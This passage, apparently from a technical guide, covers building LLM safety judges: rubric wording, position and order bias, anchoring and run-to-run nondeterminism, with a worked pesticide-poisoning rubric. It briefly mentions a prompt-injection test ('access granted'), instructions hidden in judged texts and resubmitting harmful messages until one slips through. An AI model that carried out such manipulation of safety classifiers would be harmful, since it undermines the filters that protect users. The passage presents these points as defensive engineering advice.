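The order of the options in a rubric also affects the judge's choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated a rubric's five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20 percent of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position. Reordering the criteria in a multi-criteria rubric also shifted the scores.

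Yes-or-no questions also show this bias. For five of the six models, it was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. Averaging results over a few random orders helped the models with a strong bias, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead recommends listing the highest score first and labelling the options with letters or Roman numerals. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, a builder should test any fixed order on the chosen judge.

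An "unsure" class is for texts that lack the information needed to apply the rubric. Thomas and colleagues had researchers check 500 comments that professional raters had labelled. The researchers couldn't classify up to 8 percent of the comments in each harmful category and 15 percent of the harmless ones without seeing the surrounding conversation. One comment urged someone to shoot a horse, which could have been a threat or a remark about a video game.

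The builder must also decide what happens to texts the judge marks as unsure. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are harmful. It correctly labels 80 of these as harmful and marks 50 texts as unsure, 15 of them harmful. If the filter allows the unsure texts, recall is 80 percent. If it blocks them, recall rises to 95 percent, but the filter also blocks 35 more harmless texts. If human reviewers instead judged all 50 correctly, recall would also be 95 percent, without those 35 errors.

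The rubric should define "unsure" narrowly, or the judge may use it for every difficult text. It should also avoid a default that works against the filter's purpose. A sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide lowers the severity by one level when a case is unclear. That default may suit spam, but it would be dangerous for requests about poison.

Some of the judge's replies won't fit the required format. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, excluded 4.6 percent of a judge's replies because software couldn't read them. A researcher can leave such items out, but a live filter has to decide how to handle every text. It could ask the judge again and treat a second failure as "unsure".

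### Reasons before or after the verdict

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Reasons written after the verdict can therefore explain or defend it but cannot influence it.

OpenAI's guide nevertheless recommends that the model decide first and then justify its decision in one or two sentences. This works for gpt-oss-safeguard because the model reasons in a separate channel before it writes its visible answer. If a model doesn't reason beforehand, the same instruction produces a verdict with no written reasoning behind it, as in Class-RAG. A builder using such a model should test a version that puts the reasons first, if the extra time is acceptable.

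Written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a verdict more accurate. In Zhang's experiment, half the prompts instructed the judge to divide a chatbot's response into separate claims, assess each one and combine the results. The judge called 10.7 percent of responses harmful with these prompts and 13.6 percent with prompts for a single overall assessment. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

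The judge's stated reasons may also be wrong. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy they received. One partial safeguard is to number the rules and require the judge to cite the one it applied. Ordinary code can then reject a citation to a rule that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether the judge applied a real rule correctly.

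### A rubric for pesticide texts

Suppose a builder starts with this rubric:

> Flag texts that are generally about using pesticides to poison someone or that could be dangerous. Otherwise, mark them as safe.

Three borderline texts show its faults:

1. A page from the storage guide lists the toxic dose of each product and the symptoms of swallowing it. The judge flags the page because the information "could be dangerous".
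2. A novelist asks which product a character should use to kill a neighbour, how much to use and how to hide the taste. The judge marks the request as safe because nobody in the story is real.
3. A message asks only how much weedkiller would kill a dog. The judge has to guess, and it marks the message as safe.

The third writer may be a worried owner whose dog has just eaten treated grass, or someone planning to poison a neighbour's pet. The text doesn't contain enough information to decide. A revised rubric could read:

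For example, a rubric can ask whether a text gives or seeks help with poisoning a victim with a pesticide. It defines a victim as a person, pet or farm animal, real or fictional, and help as advice on which product to use on a victim, how much to use, or how to avoid discovery. A text is HARMLESS if it does not give or seek such help. This includes safety and medical information, even if it lists toxic doses, and advice on killing weeds, insects or rodents. A text is HARMFUL if it gives or seeks help and presents poisoning a victim as a goal, even if the goal belongs to a fictional character. The label is UNSURE if the writer asks what amount would harm a victim but does not show whether they want to cause the harm or prevent it. If any part of a text is HARMFUL, the whole text is HARMFUL. The model gives one label, then quotes the words that decided it.

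The guide is now HARMLESS because it lists doses without helping anyone use them on a victim. The novelist's request is HARMFUL because the advice would work as well outside the story. The question about the dog is UNSURE, so the filter can request more information or give emergency advice that would be safe for either writer.

Some builders would want to help the novelist, and the revised rubric doesn't prove them wrong. Because it states the decision explicitly, they can change one sentence and see which verdicts change.

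The rubric has another gap when the judge reads a fourth text, a newspaper's account of a murder trial that gives the product, the amount and the method of concealment. A judge could call it HARMFUL because it describes the killer's goal and gives details that would help someone copy the crime, or HARMLESS because the newspaper isn't advising anyone. The builder could exclude news reports from HARMFUL, but then an attacker could ask for instructions in the form of a news report. A narrower exclusion might cover only reports that leave out the amount.

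### Models trained to follow a supplied policy

General-purpose models learn common ideas about harmful content during training and may apply those instead of the rubric. To try to prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, on texts whose correct label depended on the policy. For example, an insult might violate a strict hate speech policy but be acceptable under one that prohibits only threats. A model that judged the insult by its general offensiveness instead of the policy would get one of the two labels wrong.

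For each of seven subjects, including self-harm and drug sales, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. For some subjects, they also changed the definitions slightly, such as by removing one group from a list of protected groups. They call this *contradictory example training*. The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer, so they required independent readers to agree with an F1 of at least 0.9.

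CoPE had an F1 of 91 percent on hate speech, compared with 87 percent for GPT-4o, using policies and texts that weren't in CoPE's training data. On harassment, CoPE scored only 73 percent, but GPT-4o scored 30 percent because it caught few of the violations. These tests favoured CoPE because its training policies and labels came from the same process as those in the tests. On Ethos, a hate speech dataset from other researchers, both models scored 84 percent. CoPE returns only a 0 or a 1, without an explanation or any indication of uncertainty.

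Unlike CoPE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason before answering and can return classes or explanations. OpenAI tested them with several policies in one prompt and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5 percent for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI developed it.

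Those scores understate accuracy on individual policies. A model with 93 percent accuracy on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48 percent of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each prompt contained, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

The safeguard models need a lot of compute, sometimes perform worse than a well-trained classifier, and are somewhat easier to manipulate than the models they came from. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 73 percent of the time, and the original model 78 percent. A text under review could contain similar instructions, so a builder should include some in the tests.

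Developers can also start from a published policy. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies written as prompts for these models. Developers still need to test a published policy on their own texts.

### Changing only the wording

Several recent experiments gave the same judge the same texts and changed only the instructions. Zhang wrote twelve prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use them to judge six chatbots' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude labeled between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the prompt. Even among prompts that differed only in phrasing, the share labeled harmful varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

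Copyright probably accounts for most of this variation. The measured rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. It can be hard to say whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the shared definition didn't make this clear. The rate for harassment didn't vary at all, but the judge found no harmful responses in that category under any prompt, so this is weak evidence of how stable its verdicts would be on real harassment.

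Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, checked more carefully that their rewrites kept the same meaning. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and three other features. The LLM judges then decided whether software agents had behaved safely. The table shows how many more verdicts changed after a rewrite than after rerunning the original prompt. A negative number means fewer changed.

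| Judge | Sentence structure changed | Synonyms used | Exceptions moved to the front | Changed when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller judges. Putting exclusions first, as Willner and Chakrabarti recommend, can therefore change verdicts as well as make the rubric clearer. The experiment doesn't show which position produces more accurate verdicts, so a builder should test both on labelled texts.

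When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. This change had a far larger effect than any of the rewrites in the table, so their figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

The rewrites changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, no more than a rerun did. The researchers still rate it "fragile", partly because 31 percent of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. But those changes could be ordinary variation between runs. Stronger judges may be largely insensitive to wording, though one model and one policy are not enough to establish this.

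An experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests that some judges barely use the rubric. The experiment reversed the meaning of criteria for assessing answers to health questions, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8 percent of the verdicts changed in one set of answers and 32.2 percent in another. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and its mistakes may explain some of the unchanged verdicts. A builder can easily run a similar test by reversing one condition in the rubric by hand and checking that the verdicts reverse too.

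Rewording the instructions seems to change people's ratings less than language models' ratings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave ten people and five language models five versions of the same instructions for rating answers, summaries and conversations. None of the tasks involved judging safety. Agreement across the versions, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.80 for the people and averaged 0.40 for the models, compared with 0.89 when the models received identical instructions five times.

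The models were more consistent on concrete questions. Kappa averaged 0.69 when they judged whether evidence supported an answer, and 0.26 when they judged the overall quality of a conversation. Combining verdicts from several versions of the prompt also helped. Doing this selectively gave 86 percent of the benefit of using all five versions, for about twice the compute of a single prompt.

### Detailed rules or short principles

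A detailed rubric leaves less for the judge to fill in with its own standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), for example, several models assessed responses with the same six-part safety rubric. In one category, Claude Haiku marked most responses as unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The other judges were more lenient. A rule in the rubric about professional advice might have settled the disagreement.

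Detailed rules also make errors easier to correct, because a reviewer can find the rule that caused each error. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that large platforms already write such rules so that thousands of human moderators, who mostly have no discretion, will reach the same decisions.

But long rubrics can reduce accuracy. When Thomas and colleagues put 40 clauses from four policies into one prompt, the larger model did worse on all four than with separate prompts. It lost 2.6 and 2.2 percentage points on the first two policies in the prompt, 9.2 on the third and 13.7 on the last. The models were from 2023, and current ones handle long prompts much better. Even so, according to OpenAI's guide, gpt-oss-safeguard can use a policy of about 10,000 tokens but seems to work best with 400 to 600, and adding more policies slightly lowers accuracy.

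Irrelevant detail in a rubric can make the judge less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites evidence that detailed rubrics help judges assess reasoning but hurt their assessment of code when some of the criteria don't apply. If a pesticide rubric included ten clauses about explosives, the judge could apply one of them by mistake.

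Short principles cover unforeseen cases better than specific rules do. A rule against putting pesticide in someone's food doesn't cover putting it in their well, while a principle against helping anyone poison a person covers both. But two judges may interpret a principle differently, and the same judge may interpret it differently when it is reworded.

For most filters, a separate short rubric for each harm is a sensible compromise. The filter can give the judge only the rubric that matches the retrieved cases. Each rubric can open with the principle and then give rules for the boundary cases that have caused errors. If a text seems to violate the principle but no rule covers it, the judge can mark it as unsure, and a reviewer can decide the case and add a rule based on that decision.

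## How candidates are presented, and position bias

A builder can show the judge candidates one at a time, in pairs or as a list. With one candidate per call, the judge applies the rubric to each text separately. With pairs, it decides which candidate fits the rubric better, for example which is more harmful. With a list, one prompt holds all the candidates, and the judge ranks them, picks one or gives a verdict on each. The choice affects compute use and the risk of *position bias*, a change in verdict caused by an item's place in the prompt.

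Comparing every pair of n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or twice that to judge each pair in both orders. The table assumes 20 candidates of 400 tokens each and a rubric of 500 tokens.

| Format | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 20 | 18,000 |
| Every pair, one order | 190 | 247,000 |
| Every pair, both orders | 380 | 494,000 |
| One list | 1 | 8,500 |

Comparing every pair of 100 candidates would take 4,950 calls, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders. Separate calls can run in parallel, so 20 verdicts don't have to take 20 times as long as one.

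In a corpus search, where each candidate is a pair of texts, judging one pair by itself still counts as judging one candidate at a time.

Each format can cause different errors. *RLPO* (2026), which ranks product reviews, notes that scoring items separately ignores relations between them, such as whether two results repeat each other. This matters much less for a filter than for a page of search results. Pairwise comparison helps when texts differ in degree, but it produces a winner even when both are harmless. Given two pesticide storage guides, the judge may pick the one that lists more toxic doses.

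When the model judges 20 candidates in one list, its verdict on one text can depend on the others. For example, a mildly threatening message may look harmless beside several violent ones. If the model's reply can't be parsed, all 20 verdicts are lost. An instruction hidden in one candidate could also affect the verdicts on the rest.

### Reordering a list

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, measured how much the order of a list affects a model's ranking of it. They had three small language models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, rank lists of 25 films or books for a user, and shuffled each list 20 times. Their method removed random variation between runs, so only the order of the list could change the ranking. The rankings from two shuffles of the same list disagreed about the order of 15 to 21 percent of pairs, depending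 on the model and dataset (calculated from the study's rank correlations).

On the film data, Llama 3.2 3B favoured items near the end of the list. Search results usually list the most similar items first, so a judge with this bias would favour the least similar ones. Larger models would probably be more consistent, and recommending films is a more subjective task than applying a safety rubric.

### Three ways to choose from a list

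*MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (Bakagianni and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares three prompts for choosing from a short list. The MeVer system identifies the scientific paper that a social media post refers to. An embedding search and a reranker each pick a paper. They picked the same paper for 60.6 percent of posts, and that paper was correct 84.5 percent of the time. When their picks differ, a language model chooses from a few of the top candidates.

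The researchers tested the prompts on German posts where the two stages disagreed and the right paper was among the candidates. The judge was Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model.

| Method | Right paper chosen |
|---|---|
| Reranker alone | 40.7% |
| Judge picks the best paper | 52.3% |
| Judge compares the others with the reranker's favourite | 44.2% |
| Judge ranks the whole list | 48.8% |

Picking the best paper directly worked best, but the scores are consistent with a test set of only about 86 posts. If so, it was about three posts ahead of ranking and seven ahead of comparison.

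The comparison prompt that the researchers call "pairwise" shows the judge all the papers together rather than in separate pairs. It labels one as the current best guess, with an instruction to keep it unless another is clearly better, and lists each paper's retrieval rank. Any of these features could have biased the judge towards the paper the reranker ranked first, which was the wrong choice in most of these cases.

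None of the prompts has the judge assess one paper at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. The prompts also assume that one of the papers is right, so a safety filter would need a "none of these" option.

Lists can also be too long for the judge's context window. In an earlier trial with five full abstracts, about 8 percent of prompts exceeded Llama 3 70B's limit.

When GPT-5.5 was the judge and chose directly, it raised the system's mean reciprocal rank by 0.046 to 0.062 over the reranker alone, depending on the language. Using a judge only when two earlier stages disagree can therefore be worthwhile, though it doesn't correct the mistakes they share.

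### Reranking feeds to reduce exposure to harm

Pairwise comparison is better suited to ranking items. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) used it in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* to move harmful videos towards the end of a social media feed without deleting them. They built feeds of 20 YouTube videos, represented by text, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which text in each pair was more harmful, presenting every pair in both orders. The model could answer A, B or NONE. A video gained a point each time the model chose it as more harmful, and the videos with the fewest points went first.

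The NONE option stops harmless videos from gaining points against each other. Without it, the model would have to name one of two harmless videos as the more harmful, which could push that video down the feed.

The table shows results for feeds in which 30 percent of the videos were harmful. Perspective is a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is.

| Method of ordering | Average position of the first harmful video |
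|---|---|
| Original random order | 2.9 |
| Perspective | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no definition of harm | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a definition of harm | 5.4 |
| Perfect order | 15 |

GPT-3.5 ranked the posts better than both moderation tools, but still far from perfectly. Its advantage probably came partly from the choice of harms, which included clickbait and addictive content as well as hate and sexual content. There was little difference between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's tool on a dataset limited to hate speech, where the first harmful post appeared at position 13.9 with GPT-3.5 and 13.6 with OpenAI's tool.

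The study did not have GPT-3.5 score each video separately, so it can't show whether comparing pairs was worth making 380 calls per feed instead of 20. The results also depended on the model. When Llama 2 13B used the definition of harm, the first harmful video appeared slightly earlier than in the random order.

A filter that must block or allow each video can't easily use these points, because a video's points depend on the rest of the feed. In a feed with 19 harmless videos, a mildly harmful video could gain a point in all 38 of its comparisons. If ten of the other videos were more harmful, it could gain at most 18 points. A cut-off of 20 points would block the video in the first feed but allow it in the second.

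### Position bias in 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on pairs of chatbot answers. They collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0, the least random setting.

They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. These benchmarks test preference and correctness, so the results may not apply to safety verdicts.

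The researchers measured position bias by showing the judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders. An unbiased judge should choose the first position half the time, and the bias score is how far the judge's actual rate is from one half. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.192 means the judge chose one position about 69 percent of the time.

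They also measured *flips*, the share of pairs whose verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The table shows six of the judges. Self-agreement is the agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Position bias | Self-agreement | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
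| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest self-agreement and the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, so running the same prompt again can't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues advise anyone whose judge has self-agreement above 0.95 to check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

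A judge can also have a low bias score and still change many verdicts when the answers swap places. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1 percent of its verdicts but scored only 0.020, because its errors in favour of the first position and the second nearly cancelled out. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs, since it had the lowest self-agreement of the judges tested for consistency. A builder should therefore count flips as well as measure the average bias.

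Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found a similar rate for the same model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order was swapped. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the eight judges, changed 32 percent. More accurate judges generally changed fewer verdicts, but all eight showed some position bias.

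Judges tend to flip more often on harder questions. In the study of 21 judges, the median flip rate rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench, although the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell. A swap test for a safety judge should therefore include near misses, because a test on easy texts could make the judge look more consistent than it is.

Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with the experts on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, explains only part of the gap. If the verdicts "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure also excludes pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes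 them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the gap was only 6 to 21 points.

A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, so a general ranking is a poor basis for choosing a safety judge. The researchers used one prompt template and turned off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering. Results may differ for judges that reason and for models released since the tests in March and April 2026.

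### Order effects with a single candidate

When the judge scores one candidate at a time, other candidates can't affect its verdict. But the order in which the prompt lists the answer options, the rubric's criteria and any retrieved examples can still affect it.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in moderation tasks. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest with the original letters and 33 percent after the swap. On the Ethics dataset, the swap reduced Gemma 2 9B's false alarm rate from 26 to 4 percent but raised the share of violations it missed from 6 to 46 percent.

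Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B are both small models from 2024, and swapping the options reduced Qwen's false alarms on XSTest much less than Llama's, from 21 to 16 percent. Rewording the instructions without moving the options also reduced Llama's false alarms, to 49 percent, so Llama may have been sensitive to almost any change in the prompt. Still, swapping the options is an easy test to run on a gold set before using a judge.

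When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria affects the scores. Xu and colleagues had six models score stories and news summaries on four or six criteria, then compared each criterion's average score in its most and least favourable positions. The typical gap was 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and dataset, and the largest was 0.80. In a safety filter with a threshold of 3, a shift of that size could change the verdict on many borderline texts.

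One solution is to ask about each criterion in a separate call. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using two judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric. Putting all the criteria in one call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, answer "true" more often at every position in the rubric, and the increase was much larger for early and middle criteria than for those near the end. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was much less affected. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models.

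Extra "true" answers cause false positives in a safety filter when the criterion describes a harm, and let harmful texts through when it describes an exemption, such as medical advice. Using a separate call for each criterion and candidate would probably help a small judge, but ten criteria and 20 candidates would require 200 calls. With a stronger judge, one call per candidate may be accurate enough.

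Retrieved examples create a similar problem in a case lookup. Bito and colleagues cite earlier evidence that their order in the prompt can affect a model's output. If the examples always appear in order of similarity, the builder can't tell whether the nearest one has more influence because of its content or its position. Shuffling the examples and counting the changed verdicts would measure the effect of position.

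### Swapping and shuffling

Showing the model a pair of candidates in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on position. Averaging the two results also cancels a constant preference for the first or second position. But if the verdicts conflict, the swap doesn't show which is right. At GPT-5.4's flip rate on MT-Bench, about 22 of 190 pairs would have conflicting verdicts. A ranking system can count these pairs as ties, and a safety filter can treat them as uncertain.

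*LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) compares each pair in only one order to avoid doubling the number of model calls. It always puts the document with the lower search rank first, hypothesising that this will offset a preference for the first position. However, some models favour later items, as Llama 3.2 3B did with film lists. For those models, the fixed order would give a further advantage to the document that the search ranked higher.

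When a candidate consists of a reference text and a corpus text, the builder should test position alone by changing which text appears first but keeping the labels that identify the test problem and the corpus problem. If the two texts also exchanged roles, a "subset" in the contamination rubric described earlier would become a "superset".

For lists, the equivalent remedy is to shuffle the items several times and combine the rankings. Bito and colleagues found that combining the rankings from three shuffles reduced disagreement from 15–21 percent of pairs to 10–14 percent. Another method picks the best item, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats. This reduced disagreement to 8–12 percent but took 25 calls for 25 items, as many as judging each item separately, and these calls must run one after another.

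Neither method improved the recommendations much. The share of lists with a relevant item in the top five changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Shuffling made the rankings more consistent but hardly improved the models' judgement of relevance.

A third method, which estimated each model's preference for different positions and corrected for it, placed relevant items in the top five most often. In the film test with Llama, it also gave items at different starting positions more equal chances of reaching the top five. But the rankings from two shuffles still ordered about 44 to 47 percent of pairs differently, close to the 50 percent expected from random rankings. As with MiniMax M2.7, the average bias was small but individual results were unstable.

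Training on shuffled lists is another option, but *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) cites studies in which it made rerankers less effective overall.

Xu and colleagues found good evidence for varying the order of the answer options in a rubric. Using ten different orders improved the judge's agreement with people, and repeating one order ten times gave only 8 percent of that improvement. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the position bias almost unchanged. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

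### Separate calls and hidden scores

Judging candidates separately prevents them from influencing one another, but there is less evidence that it makes safety verdicts more accurate. Neither the MeVer comparison nor the feed study tested this effect. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with separate criteria.

Judging each candidate in a separate call is still the best default for most filters. In the earlier example, 20 separate calls use about twice as many input tokens as one call with the full list, which is a modest increase for most builders. The verdict on a text also doesn't depend on which other texts the search returns, so a reviewer can reproduce it and trace an error more easily.

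The judge may also be influenced by information about how the search ranked a candidate. The closest test of this showed judges a previous score instead of a search rank. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score, which was random and always below the pass mark of 4.

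Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lowered its scores by an average of 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. In another test, on company data with human labels, showing judges an earlier label prevented 48 percent of error corrections and turned 10 percent of correct verdicts towards a wrong label.

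Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried asking the judge for step-by-step reasoning and warning it to disregard the note. Neither reduced the overall effect on scores in the case they tested. Leaving the information out is therefore safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

Showing the judge a cosine similarity may have a smaller effect than showing it the note, which gave a previous verdict and contained more than a score. Similarity is useful evidence, since true matches are more common among close pairs, but the search has already used it to select the candidates. A judge that relies on it again is less likely to correct the search's mistakes. Ordinary code can store the similarity score and combine it with the verdict afterwards.

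If the prompt lists candidates or examples from most to least similar, their order reveals the ranking even without the similarity scores. The builder should shuffle them and remove labels such as "best match".

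## When repeated runs disagree

Even when a builder fixes the order of everything in the prompt, the judge may give different verdicts on the same text. In a corpus search, this changes which documents stay in the training data, and in a case lookup, it gives attackers extra chances. If a harmful message has a 10 percent chance of passing the judge on each try, sending it ten times gives a 65 percent chance that it passes at least once.

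### Why the same prompt gives different verdicts

The most familiar cause of disagreement is random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Suppose the judge gives HARMFUL a 70 percent probability and HARMLESS a 30 percent probability on a borderline text. At temperature 1, two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should return HARMFUL.

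Runs can differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A shared server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

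To measure the effect, Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company rewrote the server's calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. A builder who runs the judge on their own hardware can make the same change, but one who uses a commercial service depends on the provider to make it.

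Written reasoning is a third cause of disagreement. A judge that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and a small early difference can lead it to consider different evidence. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, compared two models' answers to 500 programming and maths prompts. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the two verdicts were combined into a win, a loss or a tie. When the judge reasoned first, 17.7 to 21.2 percent of these outcomes changed between identical runs, depending on the instructions, compared with 2.0 to 7.0 percent when it gave only a verdict.

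Some of the verdict-only prompts also left out other instructions, such as to write a reference answer first. But the gap was just as large, 19.3 against 2.0 percent, with criteria that never asked for a reference answer. This doesn't mean that builders should remove the reasoning, because the study had no human labels to show which version was more accurate. With the standard criteria, the verdict-only judge also declared ties on 43.5 percent of prompts, compared with 18.5 percent when it reasoned.

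### How often verdicts change

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two judges 29 tasks and repeated each task 50 times. Each time, the judge chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The *flip rate* is the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict, so a task with 40 votes for one answer and 10 for the other has a flip rate of 20 percent. The average flip rate was 13.6 percent. For each judge, 28 percent of tasks had a flip rate above 20 percent. The highest was 56 percent, and a rate above 50 percent is possible because votes could split three ways.

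Most of the instability came from about half the tasks. The 14 most stable tasks had an average flip rate of 2.9 percent, and the other 15 averaged 23.6 percent. The stable tasks mostly tested knowledge, role-play or information extraction, while the unstable ones mostly tested coding, writing and reasoning.

These figures probably overstate the random variation in a typical safety filter. The two answers in each task were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied randomly between runs, so position may have caused some of the flips. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, were small models from 2024 and 2025, run at temperature 1. At temperature 0, their average flip rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent.

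Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately, which is closer to how a safety judge works. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. That is enough to move a text across a nearby threshold.

Larger and newer judges also change some verdicts. Norman and colleagues repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature 0 with 17 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 3 percent of verdicts on MT-Bench and 5 percent on the harder JudgeBench differed from the judge's majority verdict for the same comparison. The newer models weren't always more consistent. GPT-5.4 differed from its majority verdict more often than GPT-4o-mini did on MT-Bench, though less often on JudgeBench. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that newer, larger models such as Qwen 3 were more consistent than Llama 3.1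 but often still fell short of standard reliability thresholds.

The changes again cluster on close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 comparisons ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40, and on the other ten, two runs of the same comparison disagreed about a third of the time. In Yorke's study, 43.4 percent of outcomes changed when GPT-4.1 had previously rated the answers exactly equal, but only about 5 percent did when it had strongly preferred one. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0 percent of all outcomes switched from one winner to the other.

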